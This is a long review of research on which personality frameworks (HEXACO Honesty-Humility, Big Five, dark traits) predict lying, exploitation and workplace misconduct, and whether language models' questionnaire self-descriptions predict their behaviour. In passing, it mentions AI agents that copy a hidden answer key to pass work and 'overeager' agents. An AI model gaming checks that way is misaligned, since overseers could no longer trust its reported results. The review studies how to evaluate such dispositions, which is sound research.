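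The Big Five did worse. Five of the studies had also used a short form of the NEO, which gave 1,650 responses:

| Trait | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio with all six traits in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 0.53 (all 16 studies) | 0.54 |
| Agreeableness | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Openness | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Extraversion | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Neuroticism | 1.18 | 1.14 |

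Agreeable people lied less, but the effect practically disappeared once Heck and colleagues took Honesty-Humility into account. The 95% interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.78 to 1.21, so Agreeableness may still have a small effect in either direction. The data were about four times as likely if Agreeableness added nothing than if it added something (a Bayes factor of about four), which is moderate evidence that it adds nothing. Openness kept a small, unpredicted effect, but the five traits together did not improve on Honesty-Humility alone.

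None of the other HEXACO factors had a clear relation to lying. Lee and Ashton had expected Conscientiousness to matter in combination with Honesty-Humility, because an exploitative person who likes rules and order should break fewer laws than an impulsive one. The data went against this, at least for dice and coin tasks. The odds of lying fell by about 14% with each decade of age, but controlling for age and sex barely changed the result for Honesty-Humility (0.56).

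### Dark traits, lie scales and self-control

The 2018 reanalysis included only one Agreeableness questionnaire and no measures of dark traits. *Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2024) addressed both gaps with 1,916 participants, who had two paid opportunities to lie, about five weeks apart. The team registered all its hypotheses before analysing the data.

Of the six measures of Big Five Agreeableness tested, several predicted dishonesty and others did not, so a researcher could conclude that Agreeableness matters or that it doesn't, depending on the questionnaire. Adding Honesty-Humility to any of the six improved the prediction of dishonesty, but none of the six improved on Honesty-Humility alone.

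All four traits of the dark tetrad predicted dishonesty, but almost entirely through what they have in common, the dark factor (D). A researcher predicting this kind of cheating could therefore replace the four scales with one score for D and lose little accuracy. This supports D more than the Triad. It does not show whether D predicts cheating better than Honesty-Humility, a question Heck and colleagues had left open. D and Honesty-Humility overlap so much that a difference would be hard to detect with such a noisy measure of lying.

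Two other kinds of questionnaire did not predict cheating. Lie scales and impression-management scales are meant to catch people who present themselves too favourably, typically by asking about virtues that almost nobody has, such as never telling a lie. Hilbig and colleagues found no relation between these scales and lying for money. Self-control and impulsivity were also unrelated to it. The self-control result fits the weak results for Conscientiousness and suggests that people who lie about a die roll mostly do so because they are willing to, rather than because they cannot stop themselves.

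### Whether honesty is a stable trait

All this assumes that honesty is a trait. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tempted children to cheat or lie in a variety of settings. Their book, *Studies in deceit*, became the classic source for the view that honesty depends mainly on the situation. On this view, a child who copies answers in class might be honest with money, so calling the child "dishonest" would explain very little.

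Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, tested the assumption again. They gave people up to three opportunities to lie, as much as three years apart, using three tasks: a coin toss, a lottery and a "mind game", in which participants make a secret choice and then report whether it was the winning one. The reward was either money, in varying amounts, or getting out of tedious work.

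Measuring consistency seems impossible if nobody knows who lied, but it can be done for a group. Suppose a quarter of people are prepared to lie on each of two tasks, and each task has a 25% chance of an honest win. If the same people are prepared to lie both times, the share who say "yes" twice is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25², or 30%. If dishonesty on the first task is unrelated to dishonesty on the second, it is only 0.44², or 19%. (These numbers are invented, and the team developed a more elaborate model.)

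Thielmann and colleagues found that dishonesty was strongly consistent in most comparisons. Both Honesty-Humility and D were related to dishonesty and to how consistent it was. This study and the one by Hilbig and colleagues each have 1,916 participants and have three authors in common, so they almost certainly share a sample and should not count as separate confirmations.

The result doesn't really contradict Hartshorne and May. In Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), Isabel Thielmann explains that earlier research compared very different situations, whereas her team chose situations with the same structure, in which people gain by lying and nobody can trace the lie. She also warns against generalising too freely from one situation to another. The result is therefore good evidence that people who lie about a coin also lie about a lottery, but much weaker evidence that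 they would deceive a friend or falsify a safety report.

The stakes may affect dishonesty less than one would expect. Heck and colleagues cite two studies in which the share of dishonest people stayed fairly stable even when the reward rose substantially. This gives some support for inferring high-stakes dishonesty from low-stakes dishonesty, but only in people and only when the lie stays the same.

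The chance of winning honestly also affects how many people lie. Schild and colleagues asked Americans to toss a coin 15 times and paid a bonus for reporting enough heads. The estimated share of people who lie (d) was 25% when an honest win was very unlikely (1.76%) and 53% when it was likely (69.64%), perhaps because a believable lie is easier to excuse. A second experiment with different materials gave 20% and 40%. Higher Honesty-Humility predicted less lying in all four conditions, with odds ratios from 0.54 to 0.81. A trait can therefore predict who is more likely to lie even when the situation doubles the number of people who do.

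Who lies may also depend on what the lie achieves. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* describes three studies in which a participant's report affected a partner's earnings as well as their own. People low in Honesty-Humility again lied more for their own profit. But some people high in Honesty-Humility lied too. They reported the outcome with equal payoffs for both players more often than chance would predict. The pattern was not fully consistent across the studies, and the researchers treat it as preliminary. If it holds up, Honesty-Humility predicts a reluctance to profit from lying more than a general commitment to the truth. Predicting false statements of every kind, including well-meant and flattering ones, would then require measuring something else as well.

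### Questionnaire items that ask about dishonesty

A sceptic could say that the link between Honesty-Humility and cheating is almost a tautology. The questionnaire asks people whether they would steal or use counterfeit money if they could get away with it, and those who say yes are more likely to lie for €5.

Heck and colleagues checked this by looking at the four facets separately:

| Facet | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio with the other three facets |
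|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Modesty | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Sincerity | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Greed avoidance | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The blunt questions about stealing and cheating are in the fairness scale, but the modesty scale predicted lying almost exactly as well without any such questions. A questionnaire could therefore predict dishonest behaviour without asking about dishonesty, which would be hard to explain if the prediction worked only because the questions described the behaviour.

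The effect was no weaker in the half of the studies that left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the task, which suggests that people weren't lying simply to be consistent with having just described themselves as dishonest.

Schild and colleagues also gave participants a separate questionnaire on greed, with statements such as "I always want more". Greed scores correlated strongly with Honesty-Humility (0.62 in absolute value) but did not reliably predict lying. So the broad factor predicts cheating better than at least one narrow scale that looks closely related to it.

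### Noisy scales and false incremental validity

The claim that Honesty-Humility adds predictive power beyond Agreeableness is a claim of incremental validity, and such claims are often wrong. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows why. On hot days people buy more ice cream, and more people drown in swimming pools. In 120 days of simulated data, ice cream sales and drownings correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation (−0.02). Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which measure temperature poorly, left a correlation of 0.33, so ice cream sales seemed to predict drownings over and above heat. The same false result appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

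The mistake comes from controlling for a noisy measure, which removes only part of the real cause's effect. The regression then attributes some of the remainder to the other predictor. Larger samples make the problem worse, because they make the leftover correlation easier to detect. Psychologists usually consider a reliability of 0.8 acceptable, but at that level Westfall and Yarkoni found false positive rates of 9% to 25%, instead of the intended 5%, in some realistic cases with 300 to 30,000 participants.

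Perhaps Agreeableness itself keeps people honest, and Honesty-Humility only seems to add something because the Agreeableness questionnaire is noisy. The numbers from Heck and colleagues allow a rough check. Noise multiplies the log odds ratio by about the square root of the scale's reliability. The log odds ratios are −0.63 for Honesty-Humility and −0.29 for Agreeableness, and the Honesty-Humility scale had a reliability of 0.74.

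1. Without noise, the effect of Honesty-Humility would be about 0.63 / √0.74, or 0.74 in size.
2. If Honesty-Humility predicts lying only because it tracks true Agreeableness, then true Agreeableness must have an effect at least that large.
3. The Agreeableness questionnaire shows an effect of only 0.29, which is 39% of 0.74.
4. Its reliability would therefore have to be 0.39², or about 0.15.

That reliability is implausibly low, given that the five other HEXACO scales in the same data had reliabilities between 0.72 and 0.81. Even if the true odds ratio for Agreeableness is at the favourable end of its interval (0.62), the reliability would have to be about 0.42, so random noise is probably not the explanation.

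The results from Hilbig and colleagues support the same conclusion. If the six Agreeableness scales and the Honesty-Humility scale were all noisy measures of a single trait, adding the Agreeableness scales to Honesty-Humility should have improved prediction a little, and so should the reverse, but only one of these additions did.

That makes content the likelier explanation, since short Agreeableness scales hardly touch on honesty, however reliably they measure the rest of the trait.

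Westfall and Yarkoni's argument weakens one part of the case for Honesty-Humility. Heck and colleagues took the second column of the facet table as tentative evidence that each facet explains something unique. But each facet had only two or three items, with reliabilities from 0.60 to 0.71, and false findings of unique effects are common under those conditions. Modesty may predict lying partly because it picks up some fairness that the fairness items missed. The first column does not have this problem because it shows each facet alone.

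### Tests by other researchers

Most of this evidence comes from a small group of collaborators. Of the 16 datasets in the 2018 reanalysis, 13 came from work involving at least one of its four authors, and the other three datasets supplied only about 700 of the 5,002 responses. The group shares its data and often registers its predictions in advance, so there is no particular reason for suspicion. But its members use similar tasks and similar participants, and tests by other researchers with other designs have been less favourable.

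*How often do you cheat?*, a study of 63 people who did three tasks, found no difference in Honesty-Humility between honest and dishonest participants. Many participants were either honest every time or dishonest every time. The sample is far too small to count for much against the larger studies. In simulations of the die-roll design by Heck and colleagues, even 400 responses gave reasonably clear evidence of a medium-sized effect only about half the time.

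*Memory‐Based Deception Detection* is harder to dismiss because it had 366 participants. Cheaters and fair players differed by only 0.22 standard deviations in Honesty-Humility, which was not significant. The temptation was strong, and 75% of those who had the choice cheated. The researchers attribute the cheating to the situation rather than to personality. This seems reasonable, since personality differences show less in behavior when most people cheat. Testing AI agents with very strong temptations could likewise hide real differences between models.

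Studies of academic cheating are more numerous and more independent, but nearly all rely on students' self-reports. In Reinhardt, Trnka and Reinhard (2022), *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating*, 311 German students reported which of 39 kinds of cheating they had ever done. Those low in Honesty-Humility reported more. Greitemeyer and Kastenmüller (2023), in *HEXACO, the Dark Triad, and Chat GPT*, asked 283 students in Austria whether they would hand in chatbot text as their own. This intention correlated at −0.27 with Honesty-Humility and at 0.24 with psychopathy. In a model with all six HEXACO factors and the three dark traits, only Honesty-Humility still had a significant effect.

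The worry about tautology is stronger here, because a student who admits on the fairness items that she would cheat will probably also report an intention to cheat. In the Austrian study, the fairness facet correlated with the intention to cheat at −0.32, modesty at −0.17, and greed avoidance at −0.14. Sincerity had no significant correlation with it.

In a larger Chinese study, *Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad*, Liang, Mao and Reiss (2025) asked 864 students how often they had misused AI in their academic work. Misuse correlated at −0.38 with Honesty-Humility and 0.37 with psychopathy. These similar correlations are probably a safer result than the paper's analysis of variance explained, which seems to favour the Dark Triad. In that analysis, the HEXACO factors explained 23% of the variance and the Triad added another 26 percentage points.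 That gain is hard to believe, because the paper's own correlations imply that the three dark traits would explain only about 20% even on their own. The correlation table also lists "Neuroticism", which is not a HEXACO factor, so there may be errors in the analysis.

Conscientiousness predicts cheating better in universities than in dice games. *The effects of personality traits and attitudes towards the rule* cites a meta-analysis by Giluk and Postlethwaite in which Conscientiousness and Agreeableness were the strongest Big Five predictors of academic dishonesty. The difference makes sense because copying an essay saves a lot of work, unlike lying about a die roll. Greitemeyer and Kastenmüller found that diligence, a facet of Conscientiousness, predicted less willingness to cheat even after controlling for all the other HEXACO facets. In the German study by Reinhardt and colleagues, wanting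 good results for little effort was the only motive that improved predictions beyond Honesty-Humility.

An agent that copies a hidden answer key is cheating on a piece of work, so it is more like the student than the dice roller. That is a reason to keep Conscientiousness in any test borrowed from human psychology, although the overeager agents that developers describe do not cheat out of laziness.

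## Which framework predicts exploitation and workplace misconduct

Exploiting someone leaves that person worse off, whereas lying about a die roll takes money from a researcher who budgeted for the loss. Psychologists study exploitation with economic games in which participants decide how much money to keep and leave for someone else. They study misconduct at work mostly by asking employees what they have done. Meta-analyses in both fields compare the rival frameworks on the same outcomes.

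### Situations that allow exploitation

*Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016) reports that people give away 20% to 30% of the money on average in the dictator game, where the recipient has no say. But up to half keep everything and about a quarter split the money equally, so there is plenty of variation for personality to explain.

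In the prisoner's dilemma, both players face the same choice. For example, each has €10 and they decide simultaneously whether to keep it or give it to the other, and the experimenter doubles any money given. If both give, each ends up with €20, and if both keep, each has €10. If only one gives, that player ends up with nothing and the other has €30. A player earns €10 more by keeping the money, whatever the other player does, but both earn less if they both keep it than if they both cooperate by giving it.

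A trait can show in behaviour only if some feature of the situation allows it. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (2020), call such features affordances and identify four that matter in games: a chance to exploit someone, a chance to respond to what someone has already done, a conflict between immediate and long-term interests, and dependence on a person whose choice is still unknown. Using definitions and questionnaires, they predicted which of 51 traits each affordance should bring out. They then pooled 770 studies that had measured these traits and prosocial behaviour (behaviour that benefits others) in six kinds of game. Of the 33 traits they had linked to an affordance, 27 correlated significantly with prosocial behaviour, compared with 3 of the other 18.

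The chance to exploit others mattered most. The table shows the correlations between four traits and prosocial behaviour in different roles, corrected for measurement error. In the trust game, a sender passes money to a receiver, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. The social dilemmas are the prisoner's dilemma and two similar group games.

| Role | Chance to exploit | Honesty-Humility | Big Five Agreeableness | Machiavellianism | Conscientiousness |
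|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Strong | 0.26 | 0.16 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Receiver in the trust game | Strong | 0.22 | 0.13 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Player in a social dilemma | Strong | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.16 | −0.01 |
| Sender in the trust game | Weak | 0.11 | 0.09 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Proposer in the ultimatum game | Weak | 0.09 | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Responder in the ultimatum game | None | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

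As predicted, Honesty-Humility matters most for dictators, who have all the power, and not at all for responders, who can only accept or refuse an offer. The kind of game accounted for 71% of the variation in its correlations, compared with 32% for Big Five Agreeableness and none for HEXACO Agreeableness. The last result fits poorly with the HEXACO view that Agreeableness reflects reactive cooperation. On that view, the correlation should be higher among responders than among dictators, who have nothing to react to, but it was 0.12 among responders and 0.11 among dictators.

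The size of the temptation also affects how well these traits predict behavior. In social dilemmas, Honesty-Humility predicted cooperation better when there was more to gain from selfishness, whereas Machiavellianism predicted selfishness better when there was little to gain, as though people high in Machiavellianism would undermine cooperation even when interests largely align. The Machiavellianism result is fragile because only four samples support it in games with little temptation. The Honesty-Humility result also seems to conflict with the cheating experiment, in which 75% of tempted participants gave in and the trait made little difference. Greater temptation probably makes Honesty-Humility more predictive only up to a point.

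### Honesty-Humility, Agreeableness and the Dark Triad in games

Across all the games, Thielmann and colleagues found these correlations with prosocial behaviour:

| Trait | Correlation | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.22 | 80 |
| Big Five Agreeableness | 0.12 | 0.10 to 0.14 | 128 |
| HEXACO Agreeableness | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 68 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.01 | 158 |
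| Narcissism | −0.11 | −0.18 to −0.04 | 38 |
| Machiavellianism | −0.16 | −0.21 to −0.12 | 43 |
| Psychopathy | −0.16 | −0.22 to −0.10 | 31 |

Honesty-Humility is clearly a better predictor than Big Five Agreeableness, since their intervals do not overlap. Its lead over Machiavellianism and psychopathy is less certain. Two narrower traits predicted slightly better than Honesty-Humility: guilt proneness (0.22) and social value orientation (0.26), which is how much weight people give to others' outcomes relative to their own. But researchers usually measure social value orientation by having people divide hypothetical sums, so using it as a predictor is close to using one game to predict another.

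All these correlations are small. Even 0.20 corresponds to only 4% of the variance. One reason is that most studies recorded a single decision, and one decision is a noisy sign of character. If a trait correlates at r with behaviour in each of k games, and behaviour in any two games correlates at c, the trait's correlation with average behaviour is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

Earlier research found a correlation of around 0.40 between people's behaviour in one game and their behaviour in another. If Honesty-Humility correlates at 0.20 with behaviour in a single game, its correlation with average behaviour over ten games would be about 0.29, and it could not exceed 0.32 however many games people played. This calculation is rough because the trait's correlation with behaviour differs between games, but it suggests that Honesty-Humility predicts how people generally treat others moderately well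 and any single choice poorly.

The result for Agreeableness depends heavily on the questionnaire. The average correlation was 0.21 in studies that used the Big Five Aspect Scales, DeYoung and colleagues' own questionnaire, and 0.08 to 0.12 in studies that used others. The 0.21 is as high as the figure for Honesty-Humility, although the two come from different sets of studies. It supports the Big Five researchers' reply that Agreeableness predicts exploitation well if the scale covers politeness properly.

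Zhao and colleagues examined politeness and compassion separately in two studies, one of 304 people dividing imaginary money and one of 256 people dividing real money. They concluded that politeness, but not compassion, was uniquely related to prosocial behaviour across their games. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In the standard dictator game, giving correlated at 0.17 with politeness in both studies, and at 0.19 and 0.17 with compassion. In the imaginary-money study, neither aspect had a significant effect when the researchers analysed them together, until they also controlled for gender. Since the two aspects correlated with each other at 0.44 and 0.56, it is hard to tell which one accounts for the giving.

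Honesty-Humility did better than both in the paid dictator game (0.30). But it had no relation to choices in the "generosity game" in either study. In that game, the player's own share was fixed at $5, and the player chose how much the partner would get, from nothing to $10. People high in the trait take less from others, but they aren't more inclined to give when giving doesn't reduce their own share.

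Participants also gave away less when the money was real, about 34% of the total in paid dictator games against 47% in imaginary ones. Thielmann and colleagues found that payment made no clear difference to the correlations for most traits, so people's accounts of what they would do may be too flattering on average but still rank them fairly well. Correlations for the Dark Triad, however, were 0.12 to 0.14 weaker in paid games, likely because people who play down their dark traits on a questionnaire also describe themselves as generous when no money is at stake. Studies that link dark traits to hypothetical choices therefore probably exaggerate the connection.

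### The dark factor against 58 other traits

The dark factor (D) was not among the 51 traits in the meta-analysis. Hilbig and colleagues (2022) tested it against 58 traits and beliefs in a large German sample, usually with more than 2,000 people per comparison. Participants made six decisions about dividing points between themselves and a stranger, and 10 points were worth €0.20. The team summarised each person's choices as an angle:

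angle = arctan((O − 50) / (S − 50))

Here S and O are the average numbers of points a participant gave to herself and to a stranger. Someone who always takes as many points as she can averages 92.5 for herself. If she picks the middle option in the one decision where her own share is fixed, the stranger averages 50, so her angle is 0°. The median angle was 35°, which a participant would get by averaging, for example, 83 points for herself and 73 for the stranger.

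For each of the 58 traits, the researchers checked whether adding it to D explained at least another 1.8% of the variance in the angle, a conventional threshold for a small effect. Only the belief that the world is a competitive jungle met this threshold, adding 2.8 percentage points. That belief had an advantage over D because participants reported it in the same session as their decisions, whereas the researchers had measured D about 110 days earlier.

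The reverse comparison is more useful for choosing between frameworks. D added 4.5 points to the prediction from Big Five Agreeableness, even though the team measured D with only 16 statements and Agreeableness with 52, taken from four questionnaires including the Big Five Aspect Scales. This weakens the argument that Agreeableness only needs a better scale. But D added less than one point to the prediction from Honesty-Humility, which was as good a predictor as D, so on this evidence a researcher could use either one.

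Even so, D and any one of the other traits together explained only 7% to 11% of the variance. The setting was also calm and anonymous, and nobody had provoked the participants. Hilbig and colleagues warn against concluding that D makes specific dark traits obsolete. Psychopathy, for example, includes a lack of inhibition that may predict impulsive acts such as reckless driving, which have little to do with how someone divides money.

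### Personality and workplace deviance

Workplace deviance, or counterproductive work behaviour, means voluntarily breaking an employer's norms in a way that harms the organisation or the people in it. It includes theft, arriving late and insulting colleagues. *A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance* (Pletzer et al., 2019) found that the HEXACO factors explained 32.17% of the variance in deviance, while the Big Five explained 19.05%. Honesty-Humility had the strongest relation with deviance, followed by Conscientiousness and then Agreeableness. Adding any sixth factor slightly increases the variance explained, but in samples this large an irrelevant one would add almost nothing, so the gap of 13 percentage points must come mostly from what the HEXACO factors measure.

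*Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model* (2020), a follow-up by Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues, pooled 29 studies to examine HEXACO's narrower traits, or facets. After correction for measurement error, deviance correlated at −0.42 with Honesty-Humility, −0.39 with Conscientiousness and −0.21 with HEXACO Agreeableness. Fairness, one of the four facets of Honesty-Humility, had a stronger correlation than any whole factor, at −0.52. Greed avoidance, another of the four, correlated at only −0.25, so averaging the facets dilutes the strongest one.

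The researchers also obtained the raw data from nine of these studies, with 2,570 participants, and calculated how much variance different combinations of traits explained:

| Predictors | Variance in deviance explained |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 18.7% |
| Fairness and diligence | 24.3% |
| Fairness, diligence and prudence | 26.0% |
| All six HEXACO factors | 24.4% |
| The nine most useful facets | 28.3% |
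| All 24 facets | 29.0% |

Fairness alone had about three-quarters of the predictive power of the full set of factors. Adding diligence, a facet of Conscientiousness, made up the difference. In the 100-statement questionnaire, these two facets take eight statements, compared with 96 for the six factors. A computer procedure picked the best facets using the same data that the researchers then used to test them, which makes the short lists look slightly better than they are, though probably not by much with so many participants.

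The six factors explained 24.4%, less than the 32.17% from the previous year, probably because the regressions did not correct for measurement error. The Big Five explained 13.3% without such a correction, so HEXACO's lead is about as large with or without the correction.

Pletzer and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues in which the Dark Triad explained 16.3% of the variance in misconduct. That is well below the figure for HEXACO and apparently about three points above the figure for the Big Five. The three-point difference is too small to settle whether the Triad or the Big Five predicts misconduct better, especially since the figures come from different samples and may treat measurement error differently. When DeShong and colleagues compared the two in the same people, the Big Five was the better predictor.

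A more recent review, *Personality and job performance* (Pletzer and Abrahams, 2025), also concludes that HEXACO explains more variance in behaviour at work than the Big Five or the Dark Triad. It covers how well people do their jobs, how much they help beyond their duties, and misconduct, and found that personality explained misconduct best. Jan Luca Pletzer worked on all three publications, and they draw on much of the same research, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

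HEXACO's advantage may also depend on the kind of misconduct. Tokiwa (2026), in *Associations of HEXACO and dark traits with power and gender harassment*, surveyed 354 Japanese employees. Psychopathy predicted "power harassment", roughly the bullying of subordinates, much more strongly (standardised coefficients of 0.32 to 0.40) than Honesty-Humility did (−0.14). Adding all six HEXACO factors to the Dark Triad explained only another 3.2% of the variance in power harassment, but another 9.6% in gender harassment, such as withholding opportunities from women. The Honesty-Humility scale had a reliability of just 0.57 in this sample, which put it at a disadvantage. Still, the power harassment result is plausible, because a person who bullies subordinates may be more callous than greedy.

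### Self-reports and overlapping questions

Researchers observe behavior directly in the games, but every measure of deviance in the 2020 meta-analysis was a self-report. People who admit to greed on a personality questionnaire may also be more willing to admit to stealing from work, which would produce a correlation even if they stole no more than anyone else. In line with this, Honesty-Humility and fairness predicted deviance less well in studies that measured personality and misconduct at different times. Pletzer and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that Big Five Agreeableness and Conscientiousness correlate more strongly with self-reported deviance than with reports by others.

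Some of the questions also overlap, since fairness statements and deviance questionnaires both cover stealing. This overlap can't explain everything, because modesty statements don't cover stealing and modesty still correlated with deviance at −0.30. But it may explain much of fairness's lead over the other facets, since fairness had almost no lead over modesty when the outcome was lying for money instead of a self-report. A researcher who kept only the fairness statements because of the workplace results might therefore be choosing the facet that best predicts what people admit to.

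Dark traits have the same problem. Tokiwa calls the simple correlation between psychopathy and harassment largely tautological, because psychologists define psychopathy partly by antisocial tendencies.

The games give a rough idea of how much these problems matter. If Honesty-Humility could correlate at most 0.32 with average behaviour over many games, its absolute correlation of 0.42 with workplace deviance looks somewhat inflated. Some of the excess may be real, because offices differ from games. The ranking of the frameworks is probably more reliable than the percentages, because shared method would inflate the results for all three.

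Circumstances at work also affect misconduct. In other meta-analyses that Pletzer and colleagues cite, abusive supervision accounts for 13.7% of the variance in deviance, and different kinds of unfair treatment account for between 2% and 9%. The figure for abusive supervision is about the same as the uncorrected one for the Big Five. It is probably inflated too, since employees who misbehave have a reason to blame their boss.

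### Why Conscientiousness matters at work but not in games

Conscientiousness shows the largest difference between the two fields of any trait. In games, its average correlation with prosocial behaviour was zero across 158 samples and almost 32,000 people, and the true correlation seems to vary little between studies. At work, its correlation with deviance was −0.39. In the regression with all six HEXACO factors, it accounted for 40% of the explained variance in deviance, slightly more than Honesty-Humility (38%).

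Most of the difference probably comes from what counts as misconduct. The usual definition of workplace deviance includes turning up late, working slowly and ignoring instructions, which is close to a description of low Conscientiousness. Dividing €10 with a stranger takes no effort, so a lazy player has no reason to be less generous than a hardworking one. Consistent with this, the Diligence facet correlated at −0.45 with deviance against the organisation, such as neglecting work, but at only −0.29 with deviance against colleagues. For Conscientiousness as a whole, the difference was in the same direction (−0.44 against −0.32) but not statistically reliable.

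Laziness cannot be the whole explanation, because conscientious people also report insulting and mistreating colleagues less. Self-control may account for the rest. Office workers have to resist small temptations every day, and giving in can get them fired, whereas a player in a typical game makes one choice and leaves. If so, Conscientiousness should matter more in games the same people play repeatedly, because a selfish move can provoke retaliation later. Thielmann and colleagues tested this and found no increase, although only 14 samples had measured Conscientiousness in repeated social dilemmas. They suggest self-control may affect only selfish people, who have an impulse to suppress, so averaging them with everyone else would hide the effect.

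Diligence and prudence are the two facets of Conscientiousness that best predict deviance in employees, but they may have opposite effects in AI agents. Diligent employees misbehave less partly because much employee misconduct consists of not working, whereas an overeager agent does too much. Prudence, the habit of thinking before acting, correlated with deviance about as strongly as diligence did (−0.38 against −0.36), and there is less reason to expect its effect to reverse in agents. Researchers who apply workplace findings on Conscientiousness to AI agents should therefore score the two facets separately.

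## Whether questionnaire scores predict what AI models do

In people, Honesty-Humility predicts who lies for money, and fairness predicts who admits to stealing from work. A developer can use these findings only if a model's scores on the same scales also predict what the model does. Almost any chatbot will rate its own modesty from 1 to 5, but finding out what that score measures is harder, and most of the evidence so far is discouraging.

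### How a language model answers a questionnaire

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave models one statement at a time with no record of earlier answers, whereas people usually read a questionnaire from top to bottom and remember what they have said. Each prompt contained a short biography (one character blogs about aquariums and is allergic to peanuts), an instruction, the statement and an answer scale. The team recorded the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. With 50 biographies, five instructions and five versions of the scale, every statement had 1,250 variants. Each model rated 419 statements, giving 523,750 answers in total.

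The variants stand in for different people, because the usual checks on a questionnaire need respondents who differ from one another.

A score is valid only if the model's answers don't change much when researchers reword the question or run the model again. Answers to the statements should also group into the same factors as they do in people. Above all, the score should predict behaviour outside the questionnaire.

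Psychologists often measure the consistency of a scale with Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k statements, it is

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

If the answers to ten statements each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, the total score has a variance of 10 and alpha is 0. If every pair of answers correlates at 0.40, the variance of the total rises to 46 and alpha is 0.87. A high alpha shows that the answers are correlated, but not that they are true.

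### The evidence that scores are valid

Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Models trained only to continue text gave answers too inconsistent to be of much use. The alphas for one of them, PaLM 62B, ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. The alphas for a version that Google had also trained to follow instructions averaged in the mid to high 0.90s.

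Two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 statements and one with 44, also agreed with each other in the instruction-trained models. Their average correlation was 0.05 for PaLM 62B, 0.87 for its instruction-trained version, and 0.90 for the best models. Scores correlated with results on other tests much as they do in people. For example, in the larger instruction-trained models, characters that scored higher on agreeableness reported less aggression.

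All these checks compare one questionnaire with another, so the researchers added a writing task. They wrote prompts that set one Big Five trait at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. Given these prompts, four models answered the 300-statement questionnaire and wrote social media posts. Separate software rated the personality expressed in the posts. Questionnaire scores correlated with the post ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

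This is the strongest positive result in the field, but the prompt could explain most of it. A prompt telling the model, for example, to be extremely unfriendly came before both the questionnaire and the posts. In most of the models tested, the prompted level correlated with the questionnaire score at 0.80 or more, and in the four that wrote posts it correlated with the ratings of those posts at 0.68 to 0.82. Even if the prompt were the only link between the scores and the posts, they would correlate at roughly 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.60, which is most of the observed 0.67. The experiment shows that capable models play a described character consistently in two formats. It is much weaker evidence about models that have not been assigned a character, or about tasks other than writing in character.

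Serapio-García warned that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks under the same prompts. He made the point in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), which announced that his work had been published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

### Self-descriptions and choices

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' self-descriptions predict their choices. They gave 12 instruction-trained models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, along with tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model was told that some of 32 cards would lose it points, and it chose how many to turn over. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion added. Other tasks measured stereotyped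 word associations and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction that research on people would suggest. Tossing a coin would get 50% right. Yet the self-descriptions themselves looked respectable. In a comparison of six smaller models before and after instruction training, the training made Big Five answers about 40% less variable and brought their correlations with self-regulation closer to the human pattern. A questionnaire can therefore pass the tests of stability and structure while failing the test of behaviour. (Telling a model to be agreeable also changed its questionnaire answers far more than its sycophancy.)

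Han and colleagues mostly compared each model with itself, across repeated runs with different settings. This tests whether a model takes fewer risks in runs where it calls itself more cautious. That is an important limit, because a company choosing between two models wants to know whether the one that calls itself more cautious takes fewer risks than the other.

Comparisons between models are not much more encouraging. Zhao and colleagues, who derived six behavioural factors from recorded agent runs, also gave the models a Big Five questionnaire. The correlations between the two sets of scores averaged only 0.11 in absolute value. Self-reported Conscientiousness correlated at 0.12 with how often a model announced its plans, and self-reported Agreeableness at −0.20 with the use of cooperative words such as "we" and "please". Neither correlation was statistically significant. The reported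 significance levels imply a sample of about 65 models, which gives a 95% interval for the Conscientiousness correlation of roughly −0.13 to 0.35. This does not rule out a correlation of 0.30, which Zhao and colleagues give as typical for people. The behaviours also match the questionnaire traits only loosely, since a model can be polite without writing "please".

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the questionnaire to the behavior much more closely. They turned 155 questionnaire statements into statements about the advice a model gives, then wrote scenarios to test each one. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 passed. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. That comparison is a little unfair, because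 the team used only scenarios on which people disagreed and made the models choose one option. But the self-ratings also often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice, and the choice of scenarios can't explain this.

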